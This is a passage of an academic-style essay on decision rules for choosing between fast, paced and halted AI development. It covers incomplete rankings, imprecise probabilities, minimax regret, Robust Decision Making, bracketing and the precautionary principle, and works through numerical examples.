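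Engineers often fill such gaps in a ranking with numerical scores. Wang describes self-driving cars that choose a route by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, although nobody claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. Researchers studying liver transplants instead simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions and discarded those that did worse on some measures without doing better on any. They left policymakers to choose among the remaining rules, which traded total deaths against regional fairness.

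### Existing people and possible people

AI could greatly change how many people ever live. A government that accepts both the person-affecting standpoint and the impersonal one, which also counts future people, will often be unable to rank two paths. Even the impersonal standpoint alone can leave paths unranked, because it is unclear whether adding a person with a mediocre life makes the world better.

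One approach sets a critical level, c, and scores a population by adding up each person's welfare minus c. Adding a life improves the world only if that person's welfare is above c. Since any exact level looks arbitrary, Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson studied views that use a range of levels. On these views, one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range, and adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the world neither better nor worse.

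Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. On a cautious path, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 70. On an expansive path, the same people each have a welfare of 60, and AI makes it possible for another 990 billion to live with a welfare of 5. The scores, in billions, are as follows.

| Critical level | Cautious path | Expansive path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 5,550 |
| 10 | 600 | −4,450 |

The two paths are unranked, and they would remain so if everyone on the cautious path had slightly better lives. Broome has objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". The extra lives on the expansive path are supposed to be neither good nor bad, yet together they stop that path from being worse overall, even though it makes 10 billion people worse off.

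Gaps in the ranking may also help avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose people flourish. Parfit described a series of populations, each larger than the last but with slightly lower welfare. If each is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses parity to block this argument, because the series need not lead to a better world if some neighbouring populations are only on a par. Gustaf Arrhenius, writing in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, finds that accepting gaps avoids some problems of population ethics but leaves others.

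### Endless futures

If civilisation could last forever, two futures might both contain infinite welfare, and neither total would be larger. The overtaking criterion compares their running totals instead. Under this criterion, one future is better than another if, from some date on, its running total is always higher.

This criterion ranks many endless futures. For example, it ranks a civilisation that produces two units of welfare in every era above one that produces one unit. But it gives no ranking if the lead keeps switching between the two futures, as could happen if two AI paths lead to civilisations that flourish in alternate eras.

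| Era | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First civilisation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second civilisation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First civilisation's lead so far | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the first civilisation's cumulative lead keeps alternating between 1 and −1 units, neither civilisation stays ahead. An extra half unit for the first civilisation in era 1 would make its lead alternate between 1.5 and −0.5, which still would not produce a ranking. The two therefore cannot be equally good, because if they were, any improvement to the first would make it better than the second.

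Discounting, which counts each era for slightly less than the one before, would rank the first civilisation higher because it flourishes first. However, the economist Frank Ramsey held that discounting future welfare merely because it comes later is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". A constant chance of extinction in each era is a better reason to give later eras less weight, because people may not be there to enjoy them.

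Paths can be hard to rank even when every possible future is finite. Suppose a path has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 units of welfare, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the sum is infinite, and expected value alone cannot rank this path against another whose expected value is also infinite. These cases matter less than the others for a decision in 2026, since they depend on speculative physics and unusual patterns of welfare.

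### Imprecise probabilities and effects nobody foresees

Two paths can also be unranked when every possible outcome has an exact score, if nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. In the example of the three paths, the fast and paced paths were unranked even on the second valuation alone, because some accepted probabilities were above 0.2 and others were below it.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the long-run effects of our actions. The milder kind arises with almost any act. Helping someone across a road might change who is born centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so these possibilities plausibly cancel out. In the other kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, research that makes AI easier to control might prevent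 a disaster, but it might also make AI more profitable and speed up its development.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) works through a case from Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for malaria nets that save a child, which is worth 10, or for a treat for a critically ill child, which is worth 1. Either gift might also affect the distant future, which is worth 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out. If the donor pays for the treat, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, and the expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. The nets might increase the population, so the donor considers any chance from 0.3 to 0.8 reasonable for them, and their expected value ranges from 15 to −60. The nets would be better if there were no long-run effects, but with those effects included the two gifts can't be ranked, because 6 falls within the range for the nets.

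Mogensen and David Thorstad have criticised such models because their decision rules permit too many choices. Kollin and colleagues answer that we shouldn't judge a description of someone's beliefs by whether it makes choosing easy. They are right, but the objection shows how little guidance imprecise probabilities may give. Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about, which would favour the nets.

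Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors, also works on unawareness, in which people cannot list everything that might happen. An adviser in 1900 could have estimated how many people cars would kill, but would probably not have thought of drive-in cinemas or suburban sprawl. An "everything else" entry would complete the list of outcomes, but it is hard to see how anyone could assign it a precise probability or score. Blume and colleagues make the related point that in ordinary decisions, people have to construct the list of possible states of the world as they deliberate.

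### Paths that change the values people judge them by

Some choices change the person who makes them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on two philosophers' accounts of such choices. L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it may change what they value. Becoming a parent is the standard example of both. Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for big decisions that transform a person, cannot be undone, and leave the person aware of the life they did not choose.

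An AI development path could change what a whole society values. Suppose children on one path grow up with AI companions and come to value constant, attentive company, while children on another path grow up without AI companions and come to value solitude and self-reliance. Each generation may sincerely judge that its own path was better. Their satisfaction would not show which path to choose, because each path would produce people who approve of it.

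Judging both paths by the values people hold today would give a ranking, but it would treat all later moral change as error, which seems wrong given how often earlier generations were mistaken. The government could instead use the values people would hold after careful reflection, but the two paths may also lead people to reflect differently. If the government accepts both sets of later values, the paths are unranked.

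Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with drifting, in which people enter a new life through inertia, without facing the decision. Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to. Societies can also drift if millions of people adopt AI companions one at a time and nobody compares the two paths.

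### Disagreement between people

A society may lack a complete ranking even if each of its members has one. Amartya Sen proposed keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, which gives the intersection of their rankings. Suppose one citizen ranks the fast path first, the paced path second and the halt last, while another ranks the paced path first, the halt second and the fast path last. Both rank the paced path above the halt, so the intersection does too, but it doesn't rank the fast path against either of the others because the two citizens disagree about it. If a third citizen ranks the halt first, the three no longer agree on how the paced path compares with the halt, so the intersection contains no ranking of any two paths.

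The more people a society consults, the fewer comparisons they will all agree on. Majority voting can decide the remaining comparisons, but the results can be circular, with majorities preferring a fast path to a paced one, a paced path to a halt, and a halt to a fast path. A vote may still be a fair way to choose a path, but it doesn't establish which path is better.

Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto* that unranked options within people's own lives can lead to circular rankings under the principle that one path is better than another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. For example, the law career is unranked with both the clarinet career and the clarinet career with a small raise. Three policies give three people the following careers.

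| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Clarinet with raise | Law | Clarinet |
| Y | Clarinet | Clarinet with raise | Law |
| Z | Law | Clarinet | Clarinet with raise |

Suppose one policy is better than another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Policy X is better than Y for Ana, and Ben's and Cleo's careers under X cannot be ranked against their careers under Y, so X is better than Y. By the same reasoning, Y is better than Z because of Ben, and Z is better than X because of Cleo, which makes the ranking circular. The principle avoids this only if it requires a policy to be at least as good for everyone else, and an unranked career does not meet this requirement. A government therefore cannot show that an AI path is an improvement just by pointing out that nobody is worse off.

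### Which gaps learning could close

A gap in a ranking is removable if learning more could close it, and permanent otherwise. Most sources of unranked pairs produce both kinds of gap.

| Source | What learning could settle | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Plural values | How much freedom and safety each path provides | How much safety a unit of freedom is worth |
| Population ethics | How many people would live, and how well | Whether adding mediocre lives is good |
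| Endless futures | Whether civilisation could last forever | How to rank futures when neither total stays ahead |
| Imprecise probabilities and unawareness | How hard alignment is, and some overlooked effects | Effects that nobody can foresee before choosing |
| Changing values | What life on a path is like | Whose values should decide |
| Disagreement | Disputes about facts | Disputes about values |

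Whether a gap about values is permanent depends on what explains it. If it comes from ignorance, moral reflection might reveal the missing ranking, so the gap is removable in principle. If it comes from vagueness, there is no hidden boundary for research to find, though people can agree to draw one. On Raz's and Chang's views, the gap is permanent. Wang observes that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, without learning anything new. In such cases they form a preference where they had none, rather than discovering that one option was better all along.

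Learning more could close some gaps in a ranking, but not before the choice has to be made. People could learn what it is like to grow up with AI companions by letting a generation do so, but by then that generation's values would have changed. Learning can also create gaps. A government that discovers an effect it had never considered may no longer be able to rank outcomes it thought it could.

The three-path example shows how removable and permanent gaps interact. Suppose the government learned for certain whether alignment is tractable or hard. If it is tractable, the fast path scores highest on both valuations, so the gap disappears even though the advisers still disagree about values. If it is hard, the fast path scores lowest on both, and the government can drop it. But the paced path then scores 40 to the halt's 30 on the first valuation and −20 to the halt's 30 on the second, and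 further research into alignment would not settle the choice between them.

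## Rules for choosing when no path is best on every view

A government that cannot rank pacing AI development against halting it still has to do one or the other, because doing nothing also puts it on some path. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some only shorten the list of options, while others nearly always select a single option, though which one depends on the rule.

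Let E(a; v, p) be the expected value of path a on valuation v when p is the probability that alignment is hard. As before, there are two valuations and p ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. Expected values are linear in p, so a path's worst result and its largest shortfall from the best path always occur at one end of that range. Most of the calculations therefore need only four cases, each valuation at p = 0.1 and p = 0.6.

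| Path | First valuation, p = 0.1 | First valuation, p = 0.6 | Second valuation, p = 0.1 | Second valuation, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 40 | 80 | −20 |
| Paced | 67 | 52 | 70 | 20 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

### Undominated and E-admissible paths

Path a is undominated, or maximal, if no single path b has E(b; v, p) > E(a; v, p) for every accepted v and p. Path a is E-admissible if, for at least one accepted pair of v and p, no other path has a higher expected value. The statistician Peter Walley developed the idea of maximality, and the philosopher Isaac Levi defended E-admissibility. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these and several other rules for people who have a set of probabilities instead of one. The definitions work the same way when there is also a set of valuations.

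All three paths pass both tests. The fast path is best on the first valuation when p is 0.1. On the second valuation, the paced path is best when p is 0.3, and halting is best when p is 0.6. If a path is best in some case, no single rival can be better in every case, so any E-admissible path is also undominated.

The tests can still exclude some paths. Suppose a slower version of the paced path scores 60 if alignment is tractable and 45 if it is hard on the first valuation, and 70 and −20 on the second. It beats the original paced path only on the first valuation when alignment is hard, by 45 to 40. If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the slower version's expected value on the first valuation is 60 − 15p against 70 − 30p for the original, which is lower for every p below 2/3. On the second valuation it is 70 − 90p against 80 − 100p, which is lower for every p below 1. Nobody on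 the government's panel has a reason to prefer the slower version, so it can be excluded.

Better evidence shortens the list further. If research ruled out every value of p at or above 0.5, the paced path would beat halting on both valuations at every remaining probability, so halting would come off the list. Troffaes sees it as an advantage of both tests that they leave fewer acceptable options as beliefs become more definite.

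The two tests give different results for options that are reliably second best. Suppose path A relies on a treaty and has a value of 100 if rival states cooperate and 0 if they don't. Path B relies on a single trusted developer, and its values are the reverse. A safe path has a value of 45 either way. The probability q that the states cooperate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Path | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
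|---|---|---|---|
| A (treaty) | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| B (trusted developer) | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Safe | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Path A is worse than the safe path when q is below 0.45, and path B is worse when q is above 0.55. Neither beats the safe path at every value of q, so the safe path is undominated. But the better of A and B is always worth at least 50, so the safe path is never best and is not E-admissible. Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. A bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails is undominated, although at every probability in that range some other bet pays more on average.

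Levi's followers can say that no belief the chooser accepts would make the safe path the right choice. Walley's can reply that nobody can name the option that should replace it. If the government can toss a coin between A and B, Levi's side is stronger, because the toss has an expected value of 50 whatever q is and therefore dominates the safe path. However, a government that settled its AI policy by coin toss might lose the public trust that either path needs, and the toss would then be worth less than 50. If the coin toss is not an option, excluding the safe path seems too strict, particularly when it falls only five points short at q = 0.5.

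Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a middle position between requiring an option to be undominated and requiring it to be E-admissible. Their criterion lets the decision maker specify how far an undominated option may depart from being E-admissible. The two requirements differ only when there are several probabilities, because both agree with ordinary expected value when there is just one, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

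### Expected value, regret and the worst case

A government that wants a single answer could make its best guess at p and at the weight for each valuation, then choose the path with the highest weighted sum of E(a; v, p). Broome recommended this approach for climate policy: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". With equal weights and p = 0.25, the fast path is worth (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5, the paced path (62.5 + 55) / 2 = 58.75, and halting 30, so the rule favours the fast path.

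With p = 0.3, the paced path wins only narrowly, by 55.5 to 55. Advisers who could not agree on a probability between 0.1 and 0.6 are unlikely to agree on whether it is above or below 0.29. On the second valuation, the fast path would also be by far the worst choice if the true difficulty matched the pessimists' guess.

The minimax regret rule selects the path whose largest regret across all cases is smallest, and it does not require choosing a single probability. A path's regret in a given case is the expected value of the best path in that case minus its own.

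| Path | First valuation, p = 0.1 | First valuation, p = 0.6 | Second valuation, p = 0.1 | Second valuation, p = 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 12 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Paced | 23 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Halt | 60 | 22 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

The paced path wins because it is never far from the best. It would also win if the government knew nothing about p and calculated regret separately in each state. The largest regrets would then be 130 for fast, 50 for paced and 70 for halt.

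Minimax regret can favour faster action over compromise or delay. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests candidate climate policies against 100 ways the world might work, and the policy that minimax regret selects cuts emissions faster. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an action's largest regret as its "maximum distance from optimality", and argues that such problems have reasonable rules but no single best one.

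A drawback of the rule is that adding a bad option can change which of the others it selects. Suppose we add an all-out path with no safeguards. On the first valuation it scores 150 if alignment is tractable and 0 if it is hard, and on the second it scores 100 and −400. Its largest regret is 230, so the rule does not select it. But when p is 0.1, its expected score on the first valuation is 135, which raises the paced path's regret on that valuation from 23 to 68. The fast path's largest regret remains 50, so the rule now selects the fast path over the paced one, even though neither path's scores have changed.

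Gamma-maximin selects the path with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum of E(a; v, p) over the accepted probabilities and, if we extend the rule, over the valuations too. The minimums are −20 for fast, 20 for paced and 30 for halt, so it selects halting. In the treaty example, both gamma-maximin and minimax regret select the safe path.

The choice here depends entirely on how the paths do when p is 0.6. If the most pessimistic adviser left and the highest accepted probability fell to 0.45, the minimums would be 10, 35 and 30, and the paced path would win. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that the rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. They make the same objection to a variant that averages the best and worst cases, since it also ignores how a policy does in between. Gamma-maximin can also lead an agent to make a plan and later abandon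 it.

### Putting two valuations on one scale

Expected value, minimax regret and gamma-maximin all compare a number from one valuation with a number from the other. This makes sense only if 20 points on the first valuation represent as much value as 20 points on the second. Within one valuation, the unit and the zero point are conventions, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Adding a constant to all its scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its ranking of options or gambles.

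Such changes alter the results of all three rules.

| Change to every score on the second valuation | Rule | New values (fast, paced, halt) | Old choice | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | Gamma-maximin | Minimums of 40, 52 and 30 | Halt | Paced |
| Multiply by 3 | Expected value at p = 0.25 | 112.5, 113.75 and 60 | Fast | Paced |
| Divide by 3 | Minimax regret | Largest regrets of 16.7, 23 and 60 | Paced | Fast |

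Maximality and E-admissibility only ever compare paths within the same valuation, so all three paths would still pass.

The government could fix a common scale by choosing two outcomes and stipulating that both valuations give each the same score. The table of three paths does this implicitly, because halting is worth 30 on both valuations and fast development is worth 100 on both if alignment is tractable. But someone has to choose the two outcomes, and different choices would give different scales.

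Whether there is a correct common scale depends on why the paths are unranked. If "better" is merely vague, the two valuations are ways of making one concept precise, and they plausibly share a unit. If Raz is right that some goods are incomparable, there may be no fact about how a point of one compares with a point of the other. The three rules would still give definite answers, but those answers would rest on a stipulation about how the goods compare. This problem doesn't arise when the dispute is only about probabilities, because there is then only one valuation.

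### Staying with the status quo

In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people with incomplete preferences should stay with the status quo unless some alternative is better on every probability they accept. The rule extends naturally to cases with several valuations by requiring that the alternative be better on all of those too. It needs no common scale and usually gives a single answer.

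Under this rule, a government choosing among the three paths in the table stays on the one it starts from, because no path beats another in all four corner cases. A government on the fast path and one that has halted would therefore choose differently, and new evidence might not bring them together. If research ruled out every p of 0.5 or more, the halted government would move to the paced path, since pacing would then be better than halting on every view. The government on the fast path would stay there, because fast development is still better at low values of p on the first valuation.

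So much depends on which AI path counts as the status quo, which is as open to dispute as the baseline for irreversibility. The status quo could be what companies will do without new laws, which is close to the fast path, or the technology people live with now, which only a halt preserves. A lawyer might instead look to existing rules, which neither forbid building superintelligence nor guarantee anyone a right to build it.

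Bewley's rule makes most sense when the status quo is familiar and the results of a change are unknown. A household with a tolerable mortgage might reasonably refuse a new one that it can't evaluate. AI development has no such familiar option, because continuing at the present speed also leads to a world that nobody has lived in. The rule seems more useful as a description of political inertia than as a reason to prefer a society's current path.

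### Robust Decision Making

The rules so far take the table as given, but in practice much of the work is drawing it up. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 to do this. The method uses computers to test strategies against many possible futures, without trying to predict which one will happen (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

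Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the steps with a 2000 study of climate policy, in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

1. The analysts built a model of the system, in which many different simulated consumers and firms decide how much energy to use.
2. They listed the policies to compare, which were a carbon tax, a technology subsidy, and both together.
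3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. There were far too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 of them to stand for the rest.
4. They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and varied those while holding the others at their average.
5. In each resulting future, they calculated the regret of each policy.
6. They mapped the conditions under which each policy did well. The combined policy was better than a tax alone if, for example, consumers and firms differed in what they wanted and could learn about new technologies by adopting them.
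7. They searched the full range of possibilities for futures in which their advice would fail, which analysts can use to design better policies before starting again.

Modern versions of the method may run a model millions of times, according to Lempert. Planners have also used it to decide how high London's flood defences along the Thames should be. They could not reliably predict from climate models how the river would change by 2100, so they looked for designs that would cope with a wide range of water levels and patterns of building.

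RDM analysts often say that their method only reveals the main trade-offs and does not determine the best strategy. Thorstad argues in *General-Purpose Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (2025) that RDM is a heuristic, a practical procedure that leaves out some information so that an institution can decide at all. On this view, RDM does not compete with expected value as an account of what makes a decision right. Whether RDM works over the long run is also hard to check because, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, its recommendations concern effects decades or centuries away, so there are no results yet to compare.

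### Doing well enough in most futures

RDM's supporters often suggest making the final choice by robust satisficing, which favours the option that does well enough in the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting something good enough instead of searching for the best.

The choice then depends on what counts as good enough. The table below shows how many of the four corner cases each path passes at different thresholds.

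| Threshold | Fast | Paced | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

At a threshold of 75, the fast path passes most often. At 50 the paced path does, and at 25 only halting passes every time. An ambitious government and a fearful one could therefore apply the same rule to the same table and reach opposite conclusions. Setting the threshold is a value judgement, so the advisers may carry their disagreement about values into the choice of threshold. They could set a separate threshold for each valuation, which would remove the need for a common scale, but they would then have to agree on two thresholds.

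Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that it may bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that a policy succeeds on *more* of the accepted probabilities than it fails on, an analyst needs a way to measure the share on which it succeeds. Weighting the probabilities evenly looks like judging each equally likely to be correct, and probabilities of probabilities average out to a single probability. If the advisers spread their confidence evenly over every p from 0.1 to 0.6, they are in effect using p = 0.35. They could then calculate expected values, which would be 47.5 for fast, 52.25 for paced and 30 for halt if the valuations had equal weight.

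A possible defence is that none of the accepted probabilities is the correct one. If the evidence is itself indefinite, the right response may be the whole range, and the size of part of the range then does not imply how likely the truth is to lie there. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Specialists in deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists. The defence fails completely when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. An analyst who treats a policy's success in 80% of simulated futures as a reason to adopt it is weighting those futures equally.

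The other objection to settling for a good-enough option is that an analyst could instead choose the one that is *best* on the largest share of accepted views, a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966. If each valuation gets half the weight and values of p are weighted evenly, the paced path is best on 47% of views, the fast path on 43% and halting on 10%.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating each view as a voter. Starr's rule is like an election in which each voter picks one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose officials draft two nearly identical versions of the paced path, one enforced through a licensing agency and the other through limits on computing power, each slightly better on half the views that favoured pacing. Each version now gets about 24%, and the fast path wins with 43%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters may support every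 candidate they find acceptable, so both versions would keep the support that pacing had before. This is an advantage because a policy can be divided into any number of variants.

It holds only if the threshold is fixed. RDM analysts usually define good enough as having low regret, and regret depends on what else is available, as we saw with the all-out path. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe even if no available alternative was much better, such as a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable and that nobody could have prevented. An absolute threshold captures this. Some precautionary rules go further and exclude paths that risk catastrophe before comparing the rest.

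They concede that approval voting may not be the best alternative, because other voting methods need no threshold. One compares the paths in pairs. The paced path is better than the fast path on 57% of views and better than halting on 90%, so it wins both comparisons, and splitting the paced path into two versions would not change the result. Pairwise comparison seems a more natural way to use the table than an arbitrary cut-off, although it still needs a measure of how many views favour each path.

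### Uses in AI policy

*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes applying methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty to AI, partly because AI's effects depend on society as much as on the technology. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on any single forecast of progress up to 2030, and recommends controls that officials tighten or relax as capabilities change. In a related family of methods, called adaptive pathways, planners decide in advance when to switch policies.

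*The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank CFG, describes five scenarios policymakers can use to test their plans, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. Such lists can go out of date as quickly as forecasts. After the advances of 2026, the AI winter looks far less plausible, and a plan that did well mainly in that scenario would now have little to recommend it.

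In RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six possible American strategies and look for "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking under any of them. This applies dominance reasoning to parts of a policy. People can act on it without resolving their disagreement, but it does not settle which of the six strategies to adopt.

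*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States avoid an all-out race and make itself resilient to whatever rivals do with advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller want the strategy to work whichever course the technology takes and to keep long-term options open. But they say explicitly that it is not meant to restrict the pace of progress, so it does little to settle the choice between the fast and paced paths.

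These resemble robust strategies, but nobody appears to have carried out a full RDM study of how fast to develop superintelligence. The main obstacle is probably the first step, building a model. Thorstad says RDM can be applied to any problem understood well enough for analysts to simulate how each option would do. Engineers can model how water flows over a wall, but there is no similar model of how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond to it. If analysts ran a bad model many times, the results would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions.

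### Do the rules permit too much?

Maximality and E-admissibility make the fewest assumptions, but they allow all three paths. Mogensen and Thorstad object that E-admissibility allows a policy if it is best under even one probability, however strong the case against it under the others. Halting, for example, is allowed only because it is best on the second valuation when p is above 0.5. Someone seeking advice on superintelligence might reasonably find it unhelpful to hear that racing, pacing and stopping are all acceptable.

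Kollin and colleagues reply that a stricter rule would forbid an option even though no available alternative is better, which is odd if the point of choosing is to get good results. They seem right about what the values and evidence require. But the government still has to act, and there are at least three proposals for what it could do.

Picking arbitrarily between unranked paths is harder to justify than picking between identical tins of soup, because the paths are not equally good and, whichever one the government picks, some citizens lose a great deal by their own standards. Those citizens are entitled to ask why, and the need to choose something doesn't explain why the government chose against them. A vote is easier to justify to them, since people can accept a fair procedure without thinking its result is the best one. Arbitrary picking also becomes riskier when a government does it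 repeatedly, because a series of such choices can lead to an outcome no one would have chosen.

The government could instead follow Chang and create a reason by committing to one path. For example, a country might resolve to put self-government first, and it would then have more reason to take the paced path. Nations do define themselves by such choices. But the country could equally well have committed itself to curing disease as fast as possible, and the act of committing gives no reason to prefer either commitment. A country also contains people who never made the commitment, and an irreversible path would bind their descendants to it.

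### Bracketing

The third proposal is to set aside unclear effects, as Kollin and colleagues do in their malaria nets example. They call this bracketing, and it has two versions.

Bottom-up bracketing considers each affected person separately and sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead to a bad choice. Suppose option A gives Dev 1 unit for certain and gives 10 units to either Eva or Finn, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Option B gives Dev nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Eva and Finn would get nothing under A. Whatever happens, B produces 20 units in total and A produces only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Eva, and likewise for Finn, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside and chooses A because it gives Dev 1 unit.

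Top-down bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, uses the largest groups for which the combined comparison is clear. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for each of these groups and better for at least one. Here the largest such group is all three people, so B wins. This version never overturns a comparison that was already clear.

Both versions can rank options in a cycle. In the next example, Gus's result is certain, while Hana's depends on an event of unknown probability.

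| Option | Gus | Hana, if the event happens | Hana, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Hana, or for Hana and Gus together, so bracketing favors A because it is better for Gus. It favors B over C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Hana whether or not the event happens, by enough to outweigh Gus's loss, so bracketing favors C over A, and the preferences form a circle. Kollin and colleagues respond that the circle is less alarming than it looks because bracketing is a theory of what to choose and need not describe what is better. When all three options are available at once, they would allow any of them, so bracketing gives no help in such cases. For choices made in stages, they first exclude plans that the ordinary ranking would reject at some stage, which prevents an agent from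 giving up value for nothing. They admit that this may handle new information badly, since learning something can change which effects are clear.

Hedden has a more basic objection to principles of this kind. When two options are on a par for one person, the reasons on each side do not cancel out exactly, so a small benefit to someone else need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because they propose that unclear effects provide no reason either way. That is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but bracketing still depends on the intuition that someone should buy the nets.

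The results also depend on how the decision maker divides up the beneficiaries. Different AI paths would lead to different people being born, so most future people would exist on only one path, and their welfare can't be compared across paths. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of people. This solves the problem but is hard to justify, since a region has no interests of its own.

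Suppose that the first valuation measures how well each path goes for people alive today, that the second measures how well it goes for later generations, and that the two can be added. Bracketing then ranks both the fast and paced paths above halting, but does not rank them against each other, because that comparison is unclear for each group and for both together. The paced path ranks above halting because its combined score is at least 72, against 60 for halting. The fast path's combined score ranges from 20 to 170, so its combined comparison with halting is unclear. It still ranks above halting because people alive today do better on it at every accepted probability, scoring at least 40, against 30 under halting.

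Bracketing would therefore rule out a halt and leave the choice between the fast and paced paths open. But the argument against halting is not convincing, because it ranks the fast path above a halt by setting aside later generations, who on these numbers would lose the most if alignment turned out to be hard. In the malaria case, the unclear effects on the future were remote from the purpose of the gift, whereas the risk superintelligence poses to the future is the main reason anyone proposed a halt.

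Kollin and colleagues would answer that we are clueless about that risk too. We may be unable to tell which actions make events such as extinction more likely, even if, as some philosophers argue, such events make the long run predictable because little would change afterwards. Attempts to prevent a disaster also often risk causing one. For example, a halt might give the lead to a less careful developer. This is a good reason to use a wide range of probabilities, but that range still includes the ones on which the fast path is a catastrophe.

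## The precautionary principle and its conflict with trade-offs

Many people who want to halt AI development argue that nobody should risk an irreversible catastrophe, however large the likely benefits. They do not use a formal rule such as gamma-maximin, which selected halting in the example of the three paths. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, calls for a ban on superintelligence because humanity won't get a second chance to avoid extinction. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi, has the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Both appeal to the precautionary principle, which has appeared in treaties on health and the environment since the 1980s.

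### Four versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, produced by a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI as a matter of international law, and discusses activities where scientists disagree about whether there is any threat. The Rio version rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify what to do, so a government could comply by funding some safety research while staying on the fast path.

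In 1998, a conference at Wingspread in the United States put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, does the same. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that the statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. Who bears the burden could decide whether development goes ahead, because developers can hardly demonstrate how a superintelligence behaves before anyone has built one.

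Other writers identify precaution with maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Unlike gamma-maximin, it ignores probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 limiting maximin to certain conditions, which he took from John Rawls.

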